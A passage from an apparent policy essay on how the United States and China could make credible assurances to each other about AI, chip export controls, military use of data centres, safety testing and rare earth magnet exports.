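CSET recommends that governments discuss signals with their rivals and include them in crisis exercises, so that each side learns what the other assumes. American officials could ask Chinese counterparts in advance what evidence would change their minds. CSET also thinks commitments are more credible when companies and officials give compatible messages. This matters especially in AI because, according to research that Patell and Guest cite, Chinese military researchers have treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of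 American state power. Another remark like Howard Lutnick's about the H20 would probably make even a careful government assurance unconvincing.

The final objection is that Congress or the next president could reverse any assurance. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift" problem, because a signal about today's government may not apply to its successor. Trump's withdrawal of Biden's order on AI safety is an example. Siddiqui and colleagues found more continuity in other areas, including export controls and a limited willingness to negotiate with China. Opinion on talks doesn't simply follow party lines. In Semafor's interviews, Republican senator James Lankford supported an AI dialogue and Democratic senator Andy Kim was open to one, while Blumenthal was wary.

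Political risk can also make an assurance more believable. *Getting Your Message Across*, a study of nine Soviet attempts to reassure Washington, argues that American policymakers believe a signal when the leaders who send it take political risks at home. Gorbachev had to persuade his military to accept the 1988 cuts, according to the National Security Archive. An American president who defended a limit on chip controls against opposition in Congress would send a stronger signal than one who traded the controls for magnets. But the same opposition would make the limit less likely to last.

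Washington could reduce this problem by choosing assurances that are useful even if brief. The suspensions of trade restrictions that Trump and Xi exchanged in 2025 lasted a year, so neither side had to trust the other for longer. Patell and Guest also suggest that the United States put assets in escrow with a third party and lose them if it breaks its word. They admit that governments have little experience with this.

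### What China could do to reassure the West

Western governments, for their part, fear that China's army will use civilian AI, that China will cut off rare earths again, and that its warnings about AI safety don't bind anyone. An easy first step for Beijing would be to publish its own version of the rule on human involvement in military decisions that Scott Bessent says the two presidents agreed on in Shenzhen. It could also explain what kind of export control it would consider legitimate.

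Stronger evidence on safety would require China to give up more. Singer reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's. China therefore has people who can do this testing. The government could give them the power to delay a leading model, and let them publish their reasons whenever they used that power.

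The fear of military use is harder to address because chips are so easy to switch to military work. China could name some civilian data centres that will not serve its army and let inspectors repeatedly audit the work done there. This would respond to the main American argument for controlling chip sales to civilian companies. Beijing would probably refuse unless Chinese inspectors could visit comparable American sites, and inspections in China would not cover data centres that it hadn't named. The audits could still support a limited bargain in which Washington licensed chips only for the sites that inspectors could visit.

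Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a Chinese leader is taking a political risk, because censorship hides most opposition. China's best signals are therefore physical ones that foreigners can check. It could license enough rare earth magnet exports for foreign manufacturers to stockpile, say, a year's supply. China would lose much of its power to threaten another embargo, but that would matter little if it never intended one. Unlike a promise about future licences, this assurance would survive a change of policy, because Beijing could stop new shipments but couldn't recall magnets already abroad.
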